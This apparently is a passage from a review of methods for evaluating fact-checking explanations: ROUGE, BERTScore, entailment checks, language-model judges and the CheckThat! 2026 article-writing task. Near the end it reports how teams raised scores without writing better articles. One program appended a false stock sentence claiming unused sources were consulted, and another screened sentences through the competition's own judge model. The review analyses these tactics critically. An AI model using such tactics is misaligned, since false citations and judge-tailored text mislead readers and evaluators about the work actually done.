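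However, journalists judged that the system's summary agreed factually with the professional one in only 67% of their ratings. Some journalists must therefore have found a summary at least as credible as the professional one even though its facts differed. Altoe and colleagues intended the study partly as a check for invented content, but ratings of five examples are a poor way to find it. They did not test whether the summaries helped journalists to judge claims correctly, and no group saw the verdict alone. In written comments, some journalists worried about how the system chose its sources and dealt with bias. Truong and Tian mention that professional fact-checkers preferred articles by humans to those written by another system, QRAFT.

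### Before or after the verdict

The systems in this section produce similar-looking texts, but the texts play different roles in reaching the verdict.

| System | Text | Relation to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PubHealth | Explanation | Separate: neither affects the other |
| L-Defense | Cases for "true" and "false" | Before: a model reads both and then decides |
| Altoe and colleagues | Explanations for the ten questions | Before: they determine the answers that the system counts |
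| Altoe and colleagues | Article and summary | After: the prompt contains the verdict |
| CLUE | Explanation of uncertainty | After: the model states its verdict first |
| French and German prompts (2026) | Justification | After: the prompt contains the verdict |

Language models write one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it. An explanation can therefore influence the verdict only if the model writes the explanation first. Even then it may not, because the model might already be likely to give one verdict and write an argument that leads to it.

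A reader cannot tell whether an explanation affected the verdict, because explanations that did and explanations that didn't both cite evidence and end with the verdict. L-Defense writes a case for "true" and a case for "false" for every claim, and the case for the chosen verdict looks like the reasoning behind it. To find out whether an explanation affected a verdict, researchers have to change or remove it and run the system again, as Wang and colleagues did, which a reader with only the finished page cannot do.

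Readers may find an explanation sound without noticing that it has no evidence behind it. Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT only a claim and its correct verdict, with no reports, and asked it to explain the verdict. Ten volunteers then rated explanations of 30 claims on a five-point scale. ChatGPT's explanations scored 3.9 for soundness, the highest of any system in the study. The best version of L-Defense, which had searched through the reports, scored 3.5. It probably helped ChatGPT that the verdicts it was given were always correct.

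An explanation written after the verdict can still help the reader check the claim if it describes the evidence accurately, whatever the system did internally. But it does not meet the standard of Guo and colleagues, who want a justification to show the reasoning that led to the verdict. It also lacks the safeguard used by the Polish team, which reworks an article when its arguments and rating do not match. A model that must justify a fixed verdict cannot change it when the evidence contradicts it.

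## How does ROUGE compare a summary with a fact-checker's own text?

Researchers usually score a machine's summary by comparing its wording with the gold justification for the same claim. The standard measure is ROUGE, which Lin (2004) developed for summaries of news articles. The score depends on both texts, so a low score can mean that either the summary or the gold justification is poor.

### What the gold justifications contain

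In 2021, Jolly and colleagues knew of only two collections of real claims with short justifications, LIAR-PLUS and PubHealth. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024) lists a third, AVeriTeC.

For LIAR-PLUS, Alhindi and colleagues removed the verdicts from PolitiFact's closing paragraphs, so including the label doesn't raise a summary's ROUGE score. The automatic deletion left some odd texts, however. One justification, for a claim about Donald Trump's political donations, starts mid-sentence with "but public records show" and ends by saying that the statement "contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts", which is PolitiFact's definition of Mostly False. A summary that sticks to the evidence would probably omit that definition and score slightly lower.

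PubHealth's justifications come from eight websites. Kotonya and Toni removed any shorter than 25 characters or ending in a question mark. They chose not to control for the purpose of each text, which varied widely from site to site. Some gold justifications are Snopes lists of what is true and what is false, others are single sentences denying the claim, and others are summaries of news stories. They warn that ROUGE gives an incomplete picture of quality for such a mixture.

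### How ROUGE counts matches

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. If a word appears twice in one text and once in the other, it counts as one match. Three figures follow from the count:

recall = matches ÷ total in the gold justification

precision = matches ÷ total in the summary

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

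"Total" means the number of words for ROUGE-1 and the number of word pairs for ROUGE-2.

Lin defined both scores as recall alone. Adding text to a summary can raise its recall but never lower it. Suppose a 904-word article contains 70% of the words in an 89-word justification. The whole article, used as a "summary", would have a recall of 0.70 without summarising anything. Its precision would be only 0.07, which brings F1 down to 0.13. Studies of fact-checking summaries therefore generally report F1.

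ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Recall is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the gold justification, precision is its length divided by the number of words in the summary, and F1 combines them as before.

Lin illustrates the difference between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with the reference sentence "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one pair of neighbouring words with it, "the gunman", so they get the same ROUGE-2 score despite their opposite meanings. ROUGE-L gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.50.

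### A wrong summary that scores 0.94

A gold justification based on the oil-spill claim might read "the 1969 spill was not the last major spill", which has nine words and eight pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE can compare two summaries with this text.

- Summary A, which is wrong: "the 1969 spill was the last major spill"
- Summary B, which is right: "serious spills happened after 1969"

| | Summary A (wrong) | Summary B (right) |
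|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 8 | 1 |
| ROUGE-1 recall and precision | 8/9 and 8/8 | 1/9 and 1/5 |
| **ROUGE-1 F1** | **0.94** | **0.14** |
| Matching pairs | 6 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 recall and precision | 6/8 and 6/7 | 0/8 and 0/4 |
| **ROUGE-2 F1** | **0.80** | **0** |
| Longest common subsequence | 8 words | 1 word |
| ROUGE-L recall and precision | 8/9 and 8/8 | 1/9 and 1/5 |
| **ROUGE-L F1** | **0.94** | **0.14** |

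Every word of summary A appears in the gold justification. Summary A lacks only the word "not", so it also lacks the pairs "was not" and "not the" and has a new pair, "was the". Summary B shares only "1969" with the gold justification, because "spills" and "spill" count as different words.

Many researchers therefore apply stemming, which strips word endings before counting matches. "Spills" then matches "spill", and summary B's ROUGE-1 score doubles to 0.29. Its ROUGE-2 score stays at zero because it shares no pair of adjacent words with the gold justification. Its ROUGE-L score also stays the same, because the spills come before the year in summary B but after it in the gold justification, so the common subsequence can include only one of the two words. Stemming does not change summary A's scores.

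A missing "not" lowers a ROUGE score less in longer texts. A summary that reproduced an 89-word justification perfectly except for one missing "not" would score 0.99 on ROUGE-1.

PubHealth contains an example close to summary A. For the false claim about Obamacare and hospital admissions, the gold justification repeats the claim almost word for word, but adds "does not require that" near the start. A system that printed the false claim as its summary would match 23 of the claim's 24 words and 23 of the justification's 27, for a ROUGE-1 score of 0.90.

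### Reading a results table

Published tables usually multiply the scores by 100. Atanasova and colleagues report these average F1 scores on their 1,255 test claims:

| How the summary was made | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four sentences of the article | 28.1 | 7.0 | 24.4 |
| Model trained only to select sentences | 35.7 | 13.5 | 31.6 |
| Joint model, which also predicts the verdict | 35.1 | 12.9 | 30.9 |
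| Best greedy selection (oracle sentences) | 43.6 | 22.2 | 39.3 |

If a summary and its justification each had 89 words, a ROUGE-1 score of 35.7 would mean that they shared about 32 of them, including many words like "the" and "of". The score measures this overlap, not the percentage of summaries that are right. A ROUGE-2 score of 13.5 would mean that they shared about 12 of their 88 pairs of adjacent words.

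The top and bottom rows are reference points for the scores in between. The top row copies the first four sentences, which takes no skill, yet it scores 28.1 because any two passages about the same claim share names and common words. The bottom row, the oracle, shows roughly how well a system could do by copying four sentences if it had access to the text it is scored against. The model trained only to select sentences gets about halfway from the top row's score to the bottom row's on ROUGE-1, and 43% of the way on ROUGE-2, which is harder to raise with common words.

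The two trained models differ by only 0.6 on ROUGE-1. Atanasova and colleagues give no margins of error, but Jolly and colleagues later calculated some for similar systems on the same number of test claims. Their 95% intervals typically extended about 0.6 above and below the ROUGE-1 score, so the gap between the two models is too small to mean much without a claim-by-claim comparison.

### Why the best possible copying scores only 44

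A summary would need exactly the same words as the gold justification to get a perfect score. Copying sentences from the article cannot achieve this because PolitiFact's journalists rewrite their findings when they sum up. In the justification for the gift-card claim, for example, an official says the cards were "an easier, more efficient and quicker way to pay people". The best-matching sentence in the article describes them as "a simpler and quicker way of compensating short-term help". The two make the same point, but the longest run of words they share is "and quicker way".

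The oracle sentences for this claim score 25.6 on ROUGE-L, while those for the claim about Milwaukee bus fares score 43.3, a little above the average. Atanasova and colleagues judge that both sets convey the main points of the justification. If they are right, the difference in score mostly reflects how freely the journalist rewrote the article.

Their example of a close match scores 60.4. The claim was that Barack Obama had promised that a stimulus programme would bring unemployment down to 5.7 or 6 percent. Of the justification's 73 words, 26 quote the claim. The oracle sentences contain the same quotation, so those 26 words match whatever evidence the sentences include. Another eight words are an invitation to comment on a newspaper's website, which no sensible summary would include.

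Because so many justifications repeat the claim, a system can raise its score by repeating it too. Russo and colleagues found that language models trained on fact-checks got higher ROUGE scores when given the claim along with the article. The claim may have helped the models pick out relevant evidence, but part of the gain could have come from repeating the claim.

The oracle score is a rough limit that applies only to systems that copy text. A system that writes its own text could in principle score higher by choosing the same words as the journalist.

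### The penalty for paraphrasing

Writing new sentences often lowers the score. ROUGE doesn't count synonyms as matches, so a system that replaces "physician" with "doctor" to help readers loses a match if the journalist wrote "physician".

Jolly and colleagues recorded the ROUGE-2 scores of their summaries at each stage of rewriting:

| Stage | LIAR-PLUS | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Selected sentences | 12.4 | 12.4 |
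| After phrase-by-phrase editing | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| After paraphrasing | 11.3 | 9.6 |

The text became easier to read as these scores fell. The researchers expected a fall because they had deliberately added new words, and they took the small size of most changes as a sign that the content had survived. But in the hikers example, the rewritten text cleared the supposed victims of a crime instead of the men police had detained. A good synonym and a factual error can lower ROUGE by the same amount, so the score cannot show which one caused the fall.

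The same uncertainty affects comparisons between copying sentences and writing new ones. *Extractive and Abstractive Explanations for Fact-Checking and Evaluation of News* (2021) compared GPT-2, an early language model that wrote its own explanations, with Biased TextRank, which ranks an article's sentences and copies the top five. Biased TextRank scored higher on the LIAR-PLUS dataset. Russo and colleagues likewise found that copying usually scored higher than writing when the language model had no training on fact-checks. In both cases, the language models may have produced worse explanations or equally good ones in different words.

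Russo and colleagues found that training on journalists' explanations helped. A model trained this way learns which facts matter, but it also learns the phrasing and layout that fact-checkers favour, and both raise its ROUGE score.

A second gold justification would reduce the problem, because a summary could match either wording. Lin designed ROUGE to accept several references and use the best match. In some of Lin's tests on news summaries, adding references brought the scores closer to human judgements. But LIAR-PLUS and PubHealth have only one justification per claim, so a summary's score depends on one journalist's wording.

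### Why the same method can get different scores

ROUGE scores are hard to compare across datasets. The oracle sentences, which mark the limit of what copying can score, reach 43.6 on ROUGE-1 for LIAR-PLUS but 39.2 for PubHealth, so a score of 35 would be closer to that limit on PubHealth. The justifications also differ in length, averaging four sentences in LIAR-PLUS and three in PubHealth.

The same simple method can get very different ROUGE scores on the same dataset. Kotonya and Toni report a ROUGE-1 score of 29.0 for a summary made of the first three sentences of a PubHealth article, while Jolly and colleagues report 23.1 for the same test. The difference changes how good Kotonya and Toni's best model looks. Its score of 32.3 is about a third of the way from 29.0 to the oracle score, but more than half of the way from 23.1.

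Part of the difference may come from the test claims, since Kotonya and Toni describe a test set of 1,183 claims and Jolly and colleagues used 1,235. The programs may also have split the articles into sentences differently, in which case "the first three sentences" would not be the same text.

Copying scores from earlier papers can also introduce errors. Jolly and colleagues list a ROUGE-1 score of 35.70 for Atanasova and colleagues' joint model on LIAR-PLUS, but the 95% interval they give, 34.23 to 35.39, does not contain it. In the original paper, 35.70 is the score of the model trained only to select sentences. The joint model scored 35.13, which is within the interval, so Jolly and colleagues may have copied the wrong row. This would not explain their PubHealth figures for the same system, where the score of 33.55 is also outside its interval, 29.79 to 31.65.

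Several other choices can change a score without any change in the quality of the summaries:

- **Recall or F1.** In a breakdown by Atanasova and colleagues, the oracle sentences have a ROUGE-1 recall of 49.2 and an F1 of 43.8. A paper that printed only "ROUGE-1" could mean either.
- **Length.** Taking the first six sentences of a LIAR-PLUS article instead of four raises ROUGE-2 from 7.0 to 8.3. Researchers also disagree about the right length for this dataset. Atanasova and colleagues chose four sentences and the 2021 comparison of GPT-2 with Biased TextRank chose five, both on the grounds that this was the average.
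- **Word preparation.** Software may or may not apply stemming or remove common words such as "the". Lin found that neither step made much difference to how well ROUGE agreed with human judges on summaries of single articles. But both steps can change the scores themselves, so a stemmed score from one paper is not comparable with an unstemmed score from another.
- **Sentence boundaries.** For texts of several sentences, Lin's ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every summary sentence and pools the matches. A program that treats the whole summary as one long sentence can give a different result. Suppose that the reference is the five words *a b c d e*, and that the summary has one sentence containing *a c e* and then another containing *a b*. Pooling finds four matching words. The longest common subsequence in the unbroken text has only three, because *b* comes too late.

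ROUGE scores are safest to compare when the same researchers scored the systems on the same claims with the same software. To reproduce a score, researchers need to know the software, its settings and the exact test claims, and ideally have the summaries too.

### What ROUGE is good for

The main advantage of ROUGE is that it requires almost no human effort. Lin cites an estimate that even a simple human evaluation of the summaries in one large competition would take more than 3,000 hours. A computer can score the same summaries in minutes and, with the same settings, will produce the same scores every time.

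ROUGE is practical for jobs too large for people to do by hand. For example, Atanasova and colleagues made about 1.5 million comparisons across the training articles to find oracle sentences. After the first pass through the data, they also measured ROUGE-2 every 50 training steps to decide which version of the model to keep.

Some evidence also suggests that ROUGE measures content. On summaries of single news articles from a 2002 competition, Lin found a correlation of 0.99 between the average ROUGE-2 scores of 14 systems and the scores that human judges gave them. The judges rated how much of a human-written summary each system had covered, which is close to what ROUGE is designed to measure, but not whether a summary gave good reasons for a verdict. The correlations were generally lower for summaries of several documents, which is what a fact-checking system has to produce when it works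 from raw sources. Lin suggests that the smaller samples in those tests may be partly responsible.

ROUGE can also show when a system has drifted off the subject or picked unhelpful material. Jolly and colleagues use it mainly for this purpose and advise readers to take the exact scores "with a grain of salt". In one experiment, they selected the sentences that most influenced a model's verdict, without using gold justifications. On PubHealth, these sentences scored 23.5 on ROUGE-1, hardly better than the 23.1 for the first three sentences of the article. Sentences from a model trained on gold justifications scored 29.9. The low score indicated that the sentences driving the model's verdict were not the ones a journalist would use to explain it.

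## Does a higher ROUGE score mean a better explanation?

A high ROUGE score means that a summary shares many words with a journalist's explanation. To find out whether it also explains the verdict better, researchers have to ask people. Atanasova and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2020, and their annotators' ranking of the summaries differed from the ranking by ROUGE score.

### What the annotators preferred

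The researchers picked 40 test claims at random and collected three explanations of each. One was the gold justification, one came from the joint model, which also predicts the verdict, and one came from the model trained only to select sentences. Three annotators, who did not know where each text came from, ranked the texts from first to third, with ties allowed, on coverage, non-redundancy, non-contradiction and overall quality. Coverage meant including the important points, non-redundancy meant leaving out repetition and irrelevant material, and non-contradiction meant not conflicting with the claim or the fact-check.

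| Average rank (lower is better) | Gold justification | Joint model | Selection-only model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| Non-redundancy | 1.48 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 0.18 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.40 | −0.10 |
| Overall | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.03 | 0.32 |

The joint model scored lower on ROUGE-1 (35.1 against 35.7) but ranked better for coverage and overall quality. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that automatic scores may not be enough to judge how informative an explanation is.

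The last column of the table weakens this conclusion. It gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers usually look for at least 0.67. On non-contradiction, the annotators agreed less than they would by chance, so we can't learn anything from those ranks. On overall quality, two annotators preferred the joint model and the third slightly preferred the other one (1.76 against 1.82). The coverage result is more reliable, because all three annotators gave the joint model the better average rank.

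The ROUGE gap between the two models was too small to mean much, so the experiment does not show that people prefer summaries with lower ROUGE scores. At most, it suggests that ROUGE did not capture a difference in coverage that all three annotators noticed. Where the ROUGE gap was large, the annotators' rankings matched the scores. The gold justification, which matches itself perfectly, also ranked first for coverage and overall.

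In individual cases, a worse explanation can get a higher ROUGE score. The gold justification for Marco Rubio's claim about mortgage defaults contains only a restatement of the claim and a question about how accurate his numbers were. The selection-only model's summary contained little more than that, so it matched the justification well. The joint model got a lower score, even though its summary included the sentence that settles the matter, which reports 699,924 cancelled modifications, slightly more than half of the total, as Rubio had said.

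### Guessing the verdict from the explanation

In a second test, annotators used an explanation to decide whether the claim was true, false, or impossible to judge because the information was insufficient. Two annotators judged each explanation. They also tried to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, but struggled to tell the ratings apart.

| Result | Gold justification | Joint model | Selection-only model |
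|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators right | 40.3% | 30.0% | 23.7% |
| Both annotators wrong | 6.4% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| Both answered "insufficient" | 6.5% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Annotators disagreed | 46.8% | 42.5% | 40.0% |

The joint model again did slightly better. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 80 explanations per model, which would mean 24 correct answers against 19. The journalists' own explanations led both annotators to the right answer only 40% of the time. This may be partly because a claim rated Half True has no obvious answer on a true-or-false scale.

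This kind of test needs no reference text and comes close to measuring whether a summary does its job of connecting the evidence to the verdict. But some annotators may have guessed the answer from the claim alone. A group that saw only the claims would have shown how often this happened. The similar test by Jolly and colleagues lacked such a group too.

An explanation can also reveal the verdict without giving any evidence for it. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2025) includes a justification that GPT-4o wrote without searching the web. The claim was that a photograph showed a riot police officer with a boot on a protester's shoulder at the 2010 G20 summit in Toronto. GPT-4o called the claim supported because the image "accurately reflects the confrontational atmosphere" of the protests. Any reader could tell the correct verdict from this justification, but it doesn't establish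 where or when the photograph was taken.

Braun and colleagues asked people whether the evidence in a report was enough to reach the verdict. They collected 185 ratings of reports on 36 claims. GPT-4o's reports were about as coherent as those from DEFAME, a system that searches for evidence, but DEFAME's reports justified their verdicts significantly better.

### Raising ROUGE with one example

DEFAME checks claims made in text and images. It plans its searches, summarises what it finds, reasons about the claim, chooses a verdict and condenses its full report into a one-paragraph justification. On MOCHEG, a collection of real claims with journalists' explanations, these justifications scored 18.7 on ROUGE-L. Two earlier systems trained on such explanations scored 24.6 and 24.8.

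Braun and colleagues then added a single example to the prompt to show the style of a journalist's explanation. DEFAME's ROUGE score rose to 25.4, higher than either trained system's. Its score on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, rose from 3.2 to 7.3.

They take this as evidence of how sensitive the measures are to particular words and phrases, not as a sign that the explanations had become much better. This seems right, since an example about one claim adds no evidence about the others. The example could still have helped DEFAME leave out irrelevant details, and only a human comparison of the two versions could rule that out. Either way, a gap of six or seven points between two systems may reflect style more than content.

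### ROUGE and human judgement in question answering

Lin found that ROUGE scores closely matched human scores for news summaries, but *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a much weaker match in question answering. Question-answering researchers had used ROUGE-L to find wrong answers from language models, often counting an answer as wrong if it scored below 0.3 against the reference answer.

Three annotators checked each of 200 answers written by a small Mistral model. The ROUGE threshold caught 96% of the wrong answers, but 60% of the answers it flagged as wrong were right. Its agreement score with the annotators was 0.14, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was correct in meaning.

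These figures probably exaggerate the problem for fact-checking summaries, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. Answers to factual questions are also short, so a correct one can easily share no words with the reference, while an 89-word explanation is more likely to share some. But length can also distort the score. The researchers found that repeating text could change an answer's ROUGE score without changing its factual content.

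### Comparing meanings with BERTScore

BERTScore is a common alternative that also compares a summary with a reference text, but does not require identical words. A language model turns every word in both texts into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. Precision is the average similarity between each word in the summary and the most similar word in the reference. Recall is calculated the same way, but starts from each word in the reference and finds the most similar word in the summary. F1 combines the two as in ROUGE.

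BERTScore gives "doctor" and "physician" similar lists of numbers, so a paraphrase lowers the score less than it would under ROUGE. But a missing "not" affects only a small part of the calculation, so a summary that reverses the journalist's conclusion can still score well. BERTScore also depends on a reference text, so any faults in that text can affect the score. When Braun and colleagues added their one example, BERTScore rose from 85.9 to 87.4, so a change in style raised this score too. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that measures based on similarity of meaning share some of ROUGE's weaknesses in detecting wrong answers.

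### Checking whether the evidence supports the text

An entailment check tests whether one passage follows from another. The usual tool is a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. A program can check a summary for faithfulness by comparing each sentence with the evidence and flagging those that no passage supports. Unlike a count of shared words, this can in principle catch a missing "not".

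The result depends on the model. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026) warn in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* that such a model may struggle with long passages, indirect support or evidence that is only partly relevant. Even a perfect model would pass any sentence copied from a source, including one with no bearing on the claim, so a summary made entirely of irrelevant copied sentences would be faithful without explaining anything.

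### Using a language model as a judge

A large language model can also grade an explanation against a rubric, a written description of what each mark means. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *CO-FACTCHECKER*, used Prometheus-2, a model trained for grading. It read 300 explanations from each system alongside the experts' own and marked them from 1 to 5 for correctness and comprehensibility. The researchers also calculated ROUGE-L and BERTScore on the full set of 987 claims. These are the results for five systems that worked without human help:

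| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Correctness | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, an agent using OpenAI's o4-mini | 0.16 | 0.83 | 4.11 | 4.26 |
| FactCheckGPT | 0.19 | 0.85 | 4.09 | 4.13 |
| FIRE | 0.20 | 0.86 | 3.96 | 3.70 |
| SAFE | 0.21 | 0.86 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| Verifier, the researchers' base model | 0.21 | 0.86 | 4.08 | 3.94 |

Among the five systems other than the researchers' full method, Deep Research had the lowest ROUGE-L and BERTScore but the highest marks from the judge. Its lead in correctness was tiny, and the other four had nearly the same BERTScore. The measures were consistent for the full method, in which a model with access to the published fact-check corrects the system's reasoning. On these claims, it had the highest ROUGE-L, BERTScore and correctness of all the systems and tied for the highest comprehensibility.

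A language model used as a judge can grade explanations wrongly. In the question-answering study, annotators accepted about a quarter of the answers that GPT-4o-mini flagged as wrong. A judge may also have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the text. Hasan and colleagues used one model to both write and criticise articles, and they note that the critic can inherit the writer's patterns of reasoning. Developers who know which judge will be used can also tailor their text to it, as one team did in a 2026 competition.

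### CheckThat! 2026: the task and its measures

CheckThat! is an annual series of competitions in automated fact-checking. Its 2026 edition added Task 3, based on work by Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated systems should produce text suitable for the public. A system receives a claim, the fact-checkers' verdict and the documents they consulted, and must write a full article with citations. One sample claim on CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3* page is that the website OpIndia had given Greta Thunberg's real name as Ghazala Bhat. The test set had 1,158 claims, with an average of 7.8 source documents each.

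In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) explain that the organisers chose measures to assess how useful the articles would be to professional fact-checkers, not how closely they resembled the experts' articles. The organisers also wanted to prevent cheating, because much of the test data was already public and a team could have copied the published articles. They call their measures "reference-free", although one uses the experts' articles.

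The final score was the average of four measures, each from 0 to 1:

- **Entailment** compares the generated article with the expert's. A program cuts both into chunks of three sentences, and an inference model finds the best match for each generated chunk among the expert's chunks. The program averages these probabilities, repeats the process in the other direction and takes the mean of the two averages.
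- **Citation recall** is the share of cited sentences that their sources support, as judged by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model that answers yes or no.
- **Citation precision** also requires every source cited for a sentence to be necessary. If removing one leaves the sentence fully supported, that source was redundant.
- **Evidence coverage** is the share of the supplied documents that the article cites at least once.

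If every cited sentence has only one source, precision and recall are identical, and a single set of yes-or-no judgements makes up half of the final score. Coverage does not depend on whether a citation is correct, although the organisers originally planned to count only documents that the article cited correctly.

Struß and colleagues also planned to rank articles by writing quality. A language model would choose the better article in each of many pairs, and the results would determine Elo ratings, as used in chess. The main leaderboard did not include this ranking.

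### The results

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, list 11 teams, although Truong and Tian count nine. These are the scores for five of the teams and for the organisers' baseline, in which GPT-5-mini wrote each article from a simple prompt and shortened sources:

| Place and team | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
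| 2. UTS (Galat and Rizoiu) | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| 3. DS@GT (Truong and Tian) | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| 5. UCPH RMT | 0.364 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.993 | 0.419 |
| 8. SourceMinds (Hasan and colleagues) | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

Entailment scores were low for every team, and the winning team's was below the baseline's. UCPH RMT had the best entailment score but the lowest citation scores of all 11 teams. The final ranking therefore depended mostly on citations and coverage.

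The scores also depended on the scoring software. An early version gave UTS 0.389 for citation precision and recall. After the organisers corrected the part that recognises citations, the scores fell to 0.299.

### Scoring higher without writing better

Truong and Tian's program first set aside any supplied documents that were empty or seemed to contain only menus, cookie notices or other irrelevant text. After the language model had written the article, the program added the stock claim that these sources "were consulted but could not be accessed", followed by citations to all of them. Truong and Tian acknowledge that they included this claim to raise the citation scores and that it does not reflect real engagement with the sources.

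Their mean score was 0.156 above the baseline, and coverage accounts for 0.143 of that. The stock sentence explains only part of the gain, because the program also passed at least one sentence from every relevant source to the language model.

Galat and Rizoiu took second place using a template instead of a language model to write their articles. The template had an opening, one sentence for each source and a conclusion. For each source, their program took the first usable sentence of the document and put "According to" and the name of the website in front. Adding those words raised the mean score by 0.020 on 3,372 validation claims.

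Before including a sentence, the program also ran the competition's judge, Llama, on it with the same prompt. If Llama returned "no", the program tried the next sentence from that source. Together, the two techniques raised the mean score by 0.027. When Galat and Rizoiu had language models write the articles instead, the scores fell. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.026 below the basic template on 29 claims, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.070 below their best version on 50 claims. They stress that this result concerns how the scoring works and that their templates do not produce the fluent prose journalism needs.

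They suspect that Outsider won by leaving out citations that the judge would have rejected. They did not test this, but omitting such citations can raise the mean score. Suppose an article cites ten sources in ten sentences and the judge accepts three. Precision and recall are both 0.3 and coverage is 1. Without the seven rejected citations, precision and recall rise to 1 and coverage falls to 0.3. If entailment stays the same, the mean of the four scores rises by 0.175.

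Removing seven unsupported sentences would improve the article. But the judge reads only sentences with citations, so a team could raise the score just as much by deleting the citations and keeping the sentences. Readers would then have no sources to check for those seven claims.

Hasan and colleagues built a more careful system, which selects evidence, plans the argument, writes 250 to 450 words and checks the citations with an inference model. It also has instructions to report any conflict between the evidence and the verdict. It came eighth, with higher citation scores than UTS, but it cited only 39% of the supplied documents. A closing sentence that cited all of them could have added up to 0.15 to its mean, less a small penalty if the judge rejected the sentence.

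It also scored below the baseline on entailment. Hasan and colleagues think its articles support individual sentences well but do not reproduce the expert's argument from the evidence to the verdict. Length may be another reason. The experts' articles averaged 2,105 words, and half of the entailment score depends on finding a match for every part of them, so a good short summary would leave many parts unmatched.

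In an experiment on 200 claims, Truong and Tian found that giving the model the correct verdict raised citation precision from 0.05 to 0.21 but entailment only from 0.298 to 0.311. The correct verdict did little to make the article match the expert's reasoning. The other three measures don't test that reasoning, so an article could cite every source accurately without explaining why the claim is false.

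### Why papers still report ROUGE-L

Papers from 2025 and 2026, including those on DEFAME and CO-FACTCHECKER, still report ROUGE-L beside newer measures. ROUGE-L lets researchers roughly compare a new system with older ones on the same dataset, and it does not depend on a judge model that a company may change or withdraw. It also indicates how well a system imitates a publisher's style, which is useful if the publisher wants its automated summaries to look like its other work.

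Developers can also use a sharp drop in ROUGE-L to find summaries worth checking by hand. But a gap as small as the one between 0.21 and 0.23 in the CO-FACTCHECKER results is not enough to decide which system explains its verdicts better.

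## Do readers judge claims better with a summary than with a label alone?

A summary could get high scores from annotators, language-model judges and ROUGE without helping readers judge a claim. To test whether it helps, researchers show claims to two groups, give only one group explanations of the verdicts, and compare the groups' judgements. The result depends on what the group without explanations sees and on how often the verdicts are wrong.

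### Why the comparison needs a label-only group

A verdict changes minds even without a summary, so the comparison group has to see the verdict too.

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,810 Americans each saw 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. For one group, the misleading posts carried no fact-check. Two other groups saw those posts with a simple "misleading" flag, attributed to experts in one group and to ordinary users in the other. The last group saw community notes, short texts in which users of the social network X explain what is wrong with a post. Everyone rated how misleading each post was on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

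Compared with no fact-check, the notes raised the ratings of misleading posts by 9.6 percentage points. Flags without an explanation also raised the ratings, by 7.1 points for the expert flag and 6.0 for the community flag. The community flag is the closest match for the notes because it credits the same kind of fact-checker. By that comparison, the explanation added 3.6 points, or about a fifth of a point on the original seven-point scale.

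### Why right and wrong verdicts need separate scores

Even with a label-only group, a single figure for overall accuracy can hide an increase in over-reliance.

The following figures are invented to show the effect. Each claim is either true or false, and a reader who rejects the system's verdict gives the opposite answer.

| | Label alone | Label with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Readers accept a right verdict | 80% | 90% |
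| Readers accept a wrong verdict | 40% | 60% |
| **Accuracy if the system is right on 90% of claims** | **78%** | **85%** |
| **Accuracy if the system is right on 50% of claims** | **70%** | **65%** |

Readers behave the same way in both bottom rows, but the summary seems to help in one and hurt in the other. With these figures, the summary raises readers' accuracy whenever the system is right more than two-thirds of the time. Researchers usually choose how many wrong verdicts to include in an experiment, so they partly decide whether the explanation will appear to work.

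The top two rows avoid this problem. A summary that helps people tell good verdicts from bad ones should widen the gap between them. Here the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30, so the summary has made readers more trusting and less discerning.

### A verdict with the evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for right and wrong verdicts and includes a group that saw no explanations. The 208 participants, recruited online from the public, each assessed eight claims from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and Full Fact. A language model with 14 billion parameters had predicted a verdict on each claim from two documents. The researchers chose the claims so that half of the predictions were wrong, and they balanced predictions with certainty above 50% against those with lower certainty.

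Everyone saw the verdict and the certainty. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation, produced with CLUE, of the model's uncertainty. The third group instead read a sentence that only repeated the verdict and certainty. All three groups could click to open the two documents, but the researchers had removed the publishers' names.

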